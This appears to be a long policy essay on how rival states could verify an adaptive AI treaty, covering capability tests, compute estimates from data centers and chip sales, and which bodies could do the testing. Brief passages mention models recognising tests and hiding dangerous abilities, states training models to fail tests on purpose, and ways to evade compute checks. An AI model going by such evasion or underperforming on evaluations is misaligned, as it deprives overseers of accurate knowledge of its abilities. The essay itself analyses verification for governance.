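The best models already scored close to the maximum on every available benchmark for finding flaws, so Epoch AI instead counted the serious vulnerabilities recorded for 21 organizations. The count was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview, so organizations were probably searching much harder. The May count was about 3.6 times the 2025 level, and if spending on the search had risen by the same factor, Mythos Preview would have found no more flaws per dollar than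 earlier methods did.

Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability in curl, a heavily audited piece of software that other AI tools had already scanned, and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the model was very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models were too. Its clearer advantages over them were that it raised fewer false alarms overall and was better at judging which flaws were serious.

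A treaty that referred to "a leap in hacking ability" would have allowed both readings. A government that wanted stricter checks could have cited the exploits, while one that didn't could have cited curl and the spending. Each would have been right about the skill it chose, even in this unusually well-documented case, with evidence from the developer, a government institute and the organizations that used the model.

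Epoch AI found that some of the confusion arose because several early comparisons used an older version of Mythos Preview, which performed about as well as GPT-5.5. AISI later tested a newer version, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3. It also finished a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which the older version had never done. If completing both ranges had been the trigger for stricter verification, Mythos Preview would have gone from not meeting it to meeting it within weeks, under the same name. A treaty would therefore have to require new tests whenever a developer substantially changes a model.

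### How tests wear out

Saturation is a particular problem for triggers because the parties can't set a trigger above a test's maximum score. Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks in AISI's narrower cyber suite on every attempt, even with only 2.5 million tokens per task. With a larger budget, models succeed so often that the institute can't calculate how long a task they can handle. It keeps the 2.5-million-token limit so that it can compare models over time, and accepts that the results understate what they can do. The parties to a treaty would face the same choice between a trigger that stays comparable from year to year and one that reflects a model's full ability.

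METR notes that companies could once help to rule out biological danger by showing that their models scored below experts on biology exams. Models now beat experts on most of these exams, but the laboratory trial suggests that a high score needn't mean that a model would give a novice much practical help. Rivals therefore can't tell whether a model is dangerous from an exam that nearly every new model passes.

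The parties would have to keep agreeing on harder tests. A state with a secret lead would have a reason to stall, since the old tests could no longer reveal that lead. A treaty could reduce that problem by setting an expiry date for each test and a default replacement in case the parties can't agree on one.

New tests would also have to stay secret from developers. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) warns that models can memorize public answers during training, which is why testers increasingly keep their questions private. A state that knew the questions could also train its model to fail them. But rival states are unlikely to trust a test they have never read.

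Models also now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

### What the results can support

Current guidance treats a score as a statement about a model under particular conditions. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that omits how the capability was elicited describes a testing configuration rather than the model. McFadyen and colleagues recommend that testers publish their methods, report performance over a range of computing budgets, and compare models at the same budgets.

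If a model's score is still rising when the computing budget runs out, AISI treats the score as a lower bound. A treaty could adopt that rule and accept a low score as reassurance only if more computing no longer raised it. On a medical benchmark, every model's score stopped rising within the usual budget. Cyber tests may not be able to meet that condition, because Mythos Preview was still improving at 100 million tokens.

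Even a well-run test may not predict what happens elsewhere. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes persistent difficulty in inferring real-world capabilities and worst-case risks from laboratory evaluations. METR suggests running in-depth human trials perhaps twice a year to check the cheaper tests. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, a small sum for a government, but developers launched four new frontier models during it.

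Treaty drafters would therefore have to decide what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. If the treaty's trigger had been "not ruled out", stricter checks would have started that year, but not if it had been "demonstrated in a laboratory", since Hong and colleagues found no significant effect with models from the same year. Their best estimate for a typical task was a 1.4-fold increase in success, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have hindered the novices or helped them a great deal.

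The cautious trigger would bring in foreign inspectors over a danger that nobody had demonstrated, which the inspected state would resent. The other trigger could leave a rival exposed for months during a trial. As a reasonable compromise, an inconclusive result could require a larger test with a minimum budget and a fixed deadline. Stricter checks would begin if the model succeeded or the deadline passed. Without the deadline, the inspected state could avoid the checks indefinitely by keeping the results inconclusive.

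## Measuring computing scale

Training a leading AI model takes tens of thousands of specialized chips, buildings to house them and a great deal of electricity. A data center that draws as much power as a city is hard to hide, so computing scale is the easiest of the three signals to observe without the developer's help. A developer could more easily distort a staff survey by wording it carefully, or a test by stopping it early. However, computing scale only measures the resources used to train a model, and the relationship between those resources and the model's capabilities keeps changing.

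### Calculating training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). The formula is:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × share of peak achieved × time

The share of peak achieved, or utilization, is well below 100% because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

Suppose a developer runs 100,000 chips for 100 days, and each chip has a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. There are 8.64 million seconds in 100 days, so at 40% utilization the run uses about 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At 30% the total is 2.6 × 10²⁶, and at 50% it is 4.3 × 10²⁶.

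If the trigger for stricter verification were 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, this run would cross it at any utilization above about 35%. An outside observer might know the exact number of chips, their type and the dates of the run, but if it could only place utilization between 30% and 50%, it could not tell whether the developer had crossed the trigger. The developer would know from its own logs, so the inspecting state would again be relying on the word of the state it is inspecting.

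A chip's peak speed depends on the number format it uses. Nvidia's H100, which analysts use as a standard unit, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit numbers. A treaty would have to specify how to count each format, or two honest engineers could report totals that differ by a factor of two.

### What outsiders can see

The best public estimates of AI data centers come from Epoch AI. Its *Methodology* describes how analysts find sites through news reports and satellite images, then look for cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations. They count and measure the cooling fans to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, which indicates how much power the computers can draw. They then infer the number of chips from the power, usually guessing the type of chip from the owner's recent purchases.

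At one Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI's analysts saw seven cooling towers with two large fans each and calculated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched a permit document. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they misidentified the type of cooling and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Epoch AI expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure.

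Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site as the largest it tracked in November, at about 1,037 MW. Colossus 2 had about 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had about 824 MW. For comparison, San Diego uses about 800 MW on average. Epoch AI also found that the record for a single site's computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

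The method also works in China, though outsiders have fewer documents to check it against. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 170 MW of power and computing capacity equal to 81,000 H100s. New Carlisle has the equivalent of roughly 700,000 H100s and about 40% more computing capacity per megawatt. An observer who knew only a site's power could therefore substantially misjudge its computing capacity.

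On paper, with 8-bit arithmetic and 40% utilization, New Carlisle could perform 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a little over six days, and the Huawei site could do so in about 54 days. Outsiders can therefore be confident that either site could cross the trigger. They can't tell whether either has, because the chips might be used to serve customers or run hundreds of small experiments. Epoch AI often doesn't know who is using a site, since AI companies' deals to rent computing are often secret.

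Only the operator knows the utilization, the purpose of the work and how separate runs are related. A developer could train a model with 1.75 × 10²⁶ FLOP, save it, and train it with the same amount again at another site. Neither run would cross the trigger, but the model would have received 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in total.

A treaty could avoid these arguments by basing the trigger on how much computing a site could do. About 17,500 H100s running at full 8-bit speed could perform 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days, so the parties could require stricter checks at any site with at least that capacity. The Huawei site has more than four times that capacity, so it would meet the threshold even if the estimate were off by a factor of 1.4. But the rule would also cover sites that only serve customers. The largest data centers passed that size long ago, so stricter checks would begin on the first day, which an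 adaptive standard is supposed to avoid.

Outsiders also miss many sites. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Governments have spies and better satellites, so they can presumably find more, but a rival would worry most about the sites that are hardest to find.

### Counting chips

Chip sales can help check the results of a search for data centers. Few companies design advanced AI chips, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses earnings reports, analysts' figures and news coverage to estimate how many each has sold. In most of its 90% confidence intervals, the high end is about twice the low end. The estimates are most reliable for Nvidia, which discloses the most, and least reliable for Amazon.

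Companies had sold the equivalent of 20.2 million H100s by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center*. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. These figures describe the whole industry well, but the 100,000 chips in the example would be only 0.5% of the 20.2 million, so a cluster of that size could go undetected within the margin of error.

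Smuggling makes national totals even less certain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI computing. The 90% confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, largely because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Even the low end is nearly three times the number of chips in the example. Customs records give some independent support. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

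A chip's location doesn't reveal who is using it. Fortune (2025) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to train models there and take the models back to China. An inspector counting chips in China would have missed that training run, and one counting chips in Malaysia might have attributed it to the wrong country.

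### Why compute drifts away from capability

Even if the parties could measure training compute perfectly, a fixed trigger would go out of date, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a collection of estimates of efficiency gains, cites an analysis of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. The analysis found that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months). Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, gives a higher range for these gains, from 3-fold to 60-fold a year.

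The table shows how far a trigger of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would have to fall to keep catching models of the same ability.

| Rate of progress | Equivalent trigger after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| Halving every 14.3 months | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 9.4 × 10²⁵ |
| Halving every 8.4 months | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 4.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Halving every 4.5 months | 4.7 × 10²⁵ | 7.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 60-fold a year | 5.0 × 10²⁴ | 8.3 × 10²² |

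After two years, estimates based on the two ends of that one analysis's confidence interval would differ by more than a factor of ten, and each party could again cite the end that suited it. The uncertainty about utilization in the worked example is small by comparison.

A fixed schedule of threshold cuts would not track the drift well. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that better methods help large training runs much more than small ones. It estimates a total gain of roughly 3,360-fold over about a decade, but the gain could be as little as 20-fold at the tiny scale of 10¹⁶ FLOP. Much of the improvement came from a single change, the adoption of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. A treaty that cut every threshold by the same percentage each year could therefore cut the low ones too fast, and its parties would have no warning of the next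 big jump.

Developers have begun to publish data that might show the drift more directly. In November 2026, OpenAI released the pretraining loss of 13 of its models. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, and the loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. If loss falls faster than growth in compute would explain, better methods or data are probably responsible. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

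OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants developers to use loss in shared safety standards. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks loss is much better for that purpose than compute alone, because efficiency gains account for much of the recent acceleration.

But the LessWrong user gw offers a less alarming explanation of the same curve in *gw's Shortform* (2026), arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up all at once. If so, a treaty body that extrapolated from the steep part of the curve would cut its thresholds much too far. Other states also couldn't repeat the measurement, because OpenAI used its own private code as the test text.

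Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. A compute trigger that counted only pretraining would also miss reinforcement learning. Counting every stage would fix this, but inspectors would then have to follow a model for as long as its developer kept training it.

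Computing used to run a model is harder to include. A larger token budget can make a model more successful without more training, as it did in AISI's cyber tests. Barnett notes that a model might need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. An inspector who relies on scale therefore has to catch the model during training, because copies of the finished model could run almost anywhere.

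A developer could also spread the training itself over many sites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, worry about groups of perhaps 5,000 chips working together. The example's 100,000 chips would fill 20 such sites, each drawing between 7 and 11 MW at the chip-to-power ratios of New Carlisle and the Huawei site. Epoch AI already finds sites below 100 MW hard to spot. For this reason, Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centers.

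### Setting a limit far below the frontier

Scher and Barnett both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. They also helped write the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Existing models could receive no more than 10²³ FLOP of further training.

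The draft is strict from the start rather than adaptive, but it is useful here because it specifies how to count compute and who may change the numbers. It counts reinforcement learning as training, and it counts low-precision operations so that developers cannot lower their totals by switching formats. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but they chose compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training.

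The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 500 times the proposed ban's limit. With a limit that low, nobody would need to argue about the exact figure in the worked example, because the run would have exceeded it more than 250 times over whether utilization was 30% or 50%.

But detecting a violation would be much harder. The same 100,000 chips could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours, and no satellite would show that they had.

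The draft therefore requires states to put every cluster larger than 16 H100s in a declared facility that inspectors can enter. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, at 40% utilization, would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. A cheater could link 100 undeclared clusters of this size and finish in 18 days if the connections were fast enough, so the parties would also have to watch for chips moving in bulk.

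Algorithmic progress would quickly weaken this rule. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, the largest safe cluster would shrink from 16 chips to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research into better training methods, which is a much greater demand than counting chips.

### Checking what the chips did

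Inspectors inside a data center still need a way to tell what its chips have been doing. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which the operator logs the work of every chip and shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden run.

In the worked example, 100,000 chips provide 240 million chip-hours over 100 days. At 50% utilization, a run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP would take 167 million chip-hours, so the operator could rule out such a run by accounting for about 31% of the total. To rule out a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, it would need to account for 99.8%. A low limit makes outside estimates less important but requires nearly perfect records.

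The inspectors would also have to check that the log was accurate. They could repeat a sample of the work in a data center that both sides trust, or install monitoring devices. Scher and Thiergart think that power use alone would be a poor way to detect what a state is computing if it is trying to disguise its work. They are more hopeful about limiting the connections between groups of, say, 128 chips. Each group could still run models to answer users' questions, but the groups could not exchange data fast enough to train a large model together.

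Inspectors could begin visiting sites and counting chips almost immediately, but most of the other methods in the survey need years of research.

### Who would change the numbers

Under MIRI's draft, a technical body would propose changes to the thresholds. If waiting would pose a security risk, its Director-General could change them immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. The council would initially consist of the United States and China, and either could veto the change.

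The main evidence would come from the monitored runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve each run, and the technical body could examine the resulting models. If models trained with 10²³ FLOP began to pass tests that previously required 10²⁴, the body would have a strong case for lowering the thresholds. Both sides would find this evidence harder to dismiss than a developer's private loss curve, but it would not reveal methods that a state developed in secret.

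Scher and Thiergart's survey is about checking a threshold that states have already agreed on. MIRI's *Summary* of the survey says states would have to adjust what counts as AI computing as algorithms improve, but it doesn't name a particular body to do this.

The veto in the draft treaty is a serious weakness. A state with unusually efficient training methods would gain the most from keeping the thresholds high, and it could undo an emergency cut after 30 days by refusing to agree to it. The drafters could reverse the default, so that an emergency cut stayed in force until both states voted to undo it. A mistaken cut would then be hard to remove, and states might insist on a very cautious Director-General. Those risks still seem preferable to the veto when the thresholds only trigger closer checks. Neither government is likely to give an official that much power over an outright ban on training,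 where a mistake would do far more harm.

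## Who could do the measuring

Whichever signals the parties choose, someone has to run the tests, read the company records and count the chips. Neither state in the earlier example could trust the other's score, because each stood to gain from the result of its own test.

An ideal measurer would have access to internal models, the skill to bring out their full abilities, no stake in the result, the ability to keep secrets, and acceptance in both Washington and Beijing. No existing organization has all five. The table gives rough ratings for seven candidates.

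| Measurer | Access to internal models | Skill | Independence | Keeping secrets | Acceptance in both capitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Full | Highest | None | Strong | Very unlikely |
| Its own government | Good where law or agreements provide it | Good | Independent of the developer at best | Strong | Unlikely |
| The rival government | None without spying | Good | Gains from a high score | Worst, from the inspected state's view | Unlikely |
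| A third country's institute | By permission | High in Britain, uneven elsewhere | Fair, but alliances matter | Fairly strong | Possible |
| A nonprofit evaluator | By permission | High, with few staff | Fair, but it needs the developer's goodwill | Fair | Doubtful if it is American or Chinese |
| An international secretariat | None yet | It would have to recruit | Strong on paper | Untested | Most likely |
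| A mixed team from both rivals | Only if a treaty grants it | High | Two opposite biases | Weak without special precautions | Plausible |

Developers have the best access to their models, but they also decide what to publish. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis, a research firm, counted 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result for that specific model, and only nine of those had one by launch. The companies may have run more tests privately, but a rival government can't use results it never sees. American developers disclose more, though METR's review of Anthropic's staff survey showed how much a developer's own choices can affect the results.

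### How the US government tests American models

The main civilian tester in the United States is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department. Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May 2026 to let it examine their models, about two years after OpenAI and Anthropic did, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to allow government safety checks* (2026). The May agreements cover unreleased models, and the tests focus on cyberattacks, biology and chemical weapons. By then CAISI had reportedly completed dozens of evaluations, some on unreleased models, and few other outsiders have had comparable access.

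In June, President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (The White House, 2026) added a second route through the intelligence agencies. It gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and to set a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, decides whether a model has crossed the threshold and become a "covered frontier model". Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners. The order expressly creates no licensing requirement.

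This is a small-scale adaptive standard, in which a model gets closer scrutiny once a signal of its capabilities crosses a threshold. If it works, it is because everyone involved answers to American law and most of them want American models to do well.

Very little of it would carry over to a treaty. China could not check a classified benchmark, and it would not accept a ruling from an agency that spies on it. The 30 days are also short, given that METR took nine weeks to review one part of one Anthropic report. They count back from a planned release, so they have no start date for a model like Anthropic's Model 2, which the company does not plan to release.

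The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the order has the NSA's director both set the standard and judge models by it, so nobody outside is placed to catch mistakes. It proposes using federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centers already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on AI companies for money. Using them would probably make the results more reliable, but it would do little to win Beijing's trust, because the centers work under contract to the US Defense Department.

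Wang (2026) reported in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the government finished the voluntary framework on August 3 but did not disclose the document, the metrics or a start date. The government had still not published it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

CAISI has lost some of its political independence. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) described an office with no permanent leader that had stopped publishing research and whose staff were reporting to the White House. The director of national intelligence chairs the administration's new AI task force, and a defense undersecretary is building its system for companies to report incidents (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).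 Putting security officials in charge makes sense if the main worry is leaks, but it makes American measurements harder for other countries to accept, especially China, which would trust those officials least.

Legislators have tried to require outside checks by law. Mintz's *AI* (2026), a law firm's monthly policy digest, describes a draft federal bill that would establish CAISI in law and require third-party audits, but the bill has stalled. In July, Illinois adopted a law requiring yearly independent audits of large frontier developers' safety practices, though such audits needn't measure what a model can do. The law applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The maximum penalty is $3 million per violation, which is less than 0.6% of any covered company's annual revenue.

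### Who tests models in China

Chinese regulators have firmer legal powers than CAISI, but they use them mostly for purposes other than measuring capabilities. Under rules that took effect in 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithms before it offers the public an AI service that could influence opinion. The main national standard for these assessments, in force since November 2025, has developers test their models with at least 2,000 questions. Most of the risks it lists concern what a model might say, such as banned political content, discrimination and breaches of privacy, so a model could pass without being tested on whether it can break into a computer network.

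The 2023 rules also exempt models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China. So the Chinese system, like the American order, does not require developers to submit internal models for testing.

In China, the work closest to dangerous-capability testing comes from research institutes, including the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which belongs to the industry ministry. In February 2025, a group of such institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. It began as a network for research and exchange with other countries, and it has no publicly known power to demand a model from a developer.

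Shanghai AI Laboratory published the best-known Chinese assessment of frontier risks in July 2025, covering both American and Chinese models. Its researchers tested for abilities such as hacking, self-replication and deception, and sorted the results into green, yellow and red zones. No model reached the red zone, but for biological and chemical risks the researchers could not rule out that most were in the yellow zone, which serves as an early warning. The models are now far out of date, but the assessment showed that Chinese testers study many of the same dangers as AISI and CAISI and are willing to publish unwelcome findings about Chinese models.

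Some Chinese scholars want to go further. Dong (2026), in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, calls for third parties to run tests that another team could repeat. Dong, who works at Tsinghua University in Beijing, also proposes tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did, and wants verification to be continuous, independent and jointly designed. Dong rejects the usual advice to build trust before cooperating, and recommends that the two countries start with technical checks because they don't trust each other. This is one academic's view and does not commit the Chinese government.

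If a test is easy to repeat, it matters much less who ran it first. When a US agency reports that a Chinese model can write an exploit and publishes the task and settings, Chinese engineers can run the same task on the same model instead of taking the agency's word for it.

### Testing a rival's released models

CAISI has come closest to this with Chinese open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, published in July 2026, CAISI downloaded the model and ran it on servers it controlled instead of using Z.ai's service, so Z.ai could not have detected the test or substituted a weaker model. CAISI then reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up properly.

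CAISI judged GLM-5.2 to be about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which came out six months earlier. At hacking, it was about as capable as an Anthropic model from four months earlier. The table shows some of the scores behind that judgment, in percent.

| Benchmark | Availability | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Public | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
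| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | Public | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | Private to CAISI | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| ExploitBench (developing exploits) | Public | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

GLM-5.2 scored 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public software test and 36 points behind on CAISI's private one. The most likely explanation is that GLM-5.2 had memorized public questions, which makes the private test the better measure. But the private test is also the only one in the table that Z.ai and the Chinese government can't repeat, so they would have to trust that CAISI had not picked tasks that favor American models.

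CAISI could retire each private test after use and publish it, so that the other side could check old results while new questions stayed secret. Writing a new test each time would cost more, though probably not much by government standards.

CAISI carried out its next evaluation jointly with UK AISI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out a week after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16. In The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that it scored 32% on ExploitBench, while the leading US models averaged 76.2%. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run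 any code on the target. The best US models did so in about 20 of 41 cases.

The testers gave up some precision to finish in only a week. Because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, they ran only a selection of cyber tests and estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone.

Even repeated measurements by the same agency can differ. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 gave the model a score of 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a margin of 0.9 points, but CAISI's assessment of Kimi K3 puts GLM-5.2 at 24%. A small change in the test setup might explain the difference. It would matter only if a trigger fell between the two figures, so it makes sense to require a repeat test whenever a score is close to a trigger.

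China can't examine American models nearly as well. The leading US models are closed, so outsiders can use them only through the developer's service, with safeguards that block many hacking and biology requests. CAISI tested the American models with some of those safeguards switched off, but Chinese testers using the public service couldn't do that, and might mistake a refusal for a lack of ability.

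Chinese testers may not get even that far. In July, the Trump administration was deciding which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI (Constantin 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*). Anthropic later limited Mythos 5.1 to a set of US organizations. The United States can measure China's best public models fairly accurately, but China often can't test America's at all. A treaty that relied on each side testing the other's releases would suit the United States much better than China.

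### How each side receives the other's results

Chinese developers tend to rate their models more highly than CAISI does. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on CAISI's private software test. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier, but DeepSeek's own technical report suggests a smaller gap, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*.

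The two sides could get different results without either of them lying. CAISI found that scores on its mathematics tests fell by 5–10% when it left out a prompt that Z.ai recommends. The choice of tests matters too. In October, the private evaluator Artificial Analysis ranked Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro fourth in the world, three points behind the best American model, and ranked a DeepSeek model second on a cybersecurity test (박, 2026, *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권*). These models were newer than those CAISI had tested, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other, but a government could cite whichever set suited its argument.

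The sharper Chinese objection, made by Dong, is that US institutions write the standards, apply them to US companies' products and then decide who gets access, based more on alliances than on safety records. To Beijing, such a system looks inseparable from those companies' interests.

This has some merit. When CAISI evaluated Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, it also measured political censorship and reported that the model was highly censored in Chinese. American agencies buying software may well want to know that, but it has no bearing on whether the model is dangerous. Including it also makes it easier for Chinese officials to dismiss the rest of the evaluation as propaganda, so a tester that wanted both governments to believe its results would leave it out.

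American officials are no more easily reassured by what they can test. A November report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that Chinese models can behave in ways "ordinary evaluations may not detect". It also attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models, recommends building an American alternative, and has a classified annex. The warning may be right, but a Chinese reader would find it in the same document as a trade complaint and secret evidence. Dong argues similarly that a Chinese safety pledge without outside verification, however sincere, gives Washington little reassurance.

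### Why released models are not enough

Testing a rival's released models shows the minimum the rival can do. It is harder to determine how far its best internal model exceeds that minimum, but this gap is what matters for a treaty.

The scale that CAISI uses to compare models can illustrate how much a rival could miss by testing only released models. A gain of 400 points on that scale multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. If a state's best released model solves half the tasks in a treaty's test, its odds are 1 to 1, and the rival would see a score of 50% however capable the state's internal models were. If the trigger for stricter checks is 75%, an internal model 200 points ahead would have odds of about 3.2 to 1 and solve 76% of the tasks, just enough to cross it. A model 400 points ahead would solve 91%.

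An observer could estimate how far a developer's internal models are ahead of its public ones from its past releases. If the developer has usually released models three months after its staff began using them, its internal frontier should be about three months' progress ahead. This estimate is reliable only while the developer keeps to that pattern. A company may instead hold back its best model, as Anthropic did with Model 2, and is most likely to do so when the model is unusually powerful.

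Treaty drafters also have to consider how measurement would affect releases. If testers can examine only published models, publishing a strong model brings inspections, and a developer can avoid them by keeping the model private. China's leaders have not settled how open they want their companies to be. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Xi Jinping called in July for openness and also for AI to be secure and controllable. A badly designed trigger could push him towards control and deprive outsiders of their best source of information about Chinese AI. The treaty could remove the incentive to keep models private by requiring each state to declare its strongest models, whether or not it plans to release them.

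Intelligence agencies could help check such declarations. An informant might reveal that an undeclared model exists, and intercepted messages might include a developer's own test scores. Satellites could show a new data center that no public product accounts for. None of this measures capability as well as a test does, so intelligence is more useful for deciding where to look. A state that suspects a hidden model could ask for inspectors to visit a particular site and gather evidence that both sides can see.

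### National or neutral testers

People who favor national testers argue that a neutral tester is of little use without access to the models. A government can pass a law compelling companies within its borders to give access, clear staff to handle secrets, and punish leaks. So far, the governments with the most at stake have let companies choose whether to submit their internal models, but they could quickly make it mandatory, which an international body could not do.

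The opposing argument is that access is worth little if the other capital doesn't believe the result, however good the scientists are.

Britain's AISI looks like a compromise. It has highly skilled staff, and leading American developers have let it test models before release. It may also have some standing in China. Dong opens the case for verification with an AISI report on 19 unauthorized actions by AI agents and treats the findings as reliable, though it probably helped that the models were American.

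But AISI's access depends on Washington. In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute until the US government had tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic had already withheld Mythos 5.1. A senior official explained the policy by saying, "Because they're American companies". By October 11 the administration had reversed the request, according to a Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026).

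The interruption was brief, but it affected a close ally with one of the best-funded institutes in the world. A neutral country that China found more acceptable would probably have less access to American models. AISI's joint work with CAISI on Kimi K3 also makes AISI look to Beijing like part of the American side. Both institutes belong to a ten-member network of government testers that does not include China.

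Nonprofits such as METR face the same problem with companies instead of governments. They see only what a developer agrees to show them, and a nonprofit that published a damaging result might find it harder to get access next time. A treaty could fix this by giving a nonprofit public funding and a legal right of access. But the nonprofit would then be an official inspector in effect, and the Chinese government would question why an American organization had that role.

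An international secretariat would have the best claim to neutrality, but it would begin with no models to test and few people able to do the testing. It would have to hire from a small pool of experts, many of whom work for American and Chinese developers at salaries that an international organization would struggle to match. Each government would also worry that the other had placed spies among the staff, since employees would keep their national citizenship. These problems are serious but not permanent. A secretariat could start by keeping the agreed tests, checking that both sides ran them the same way and publishing the results. It could then take on its own testing as it hired.

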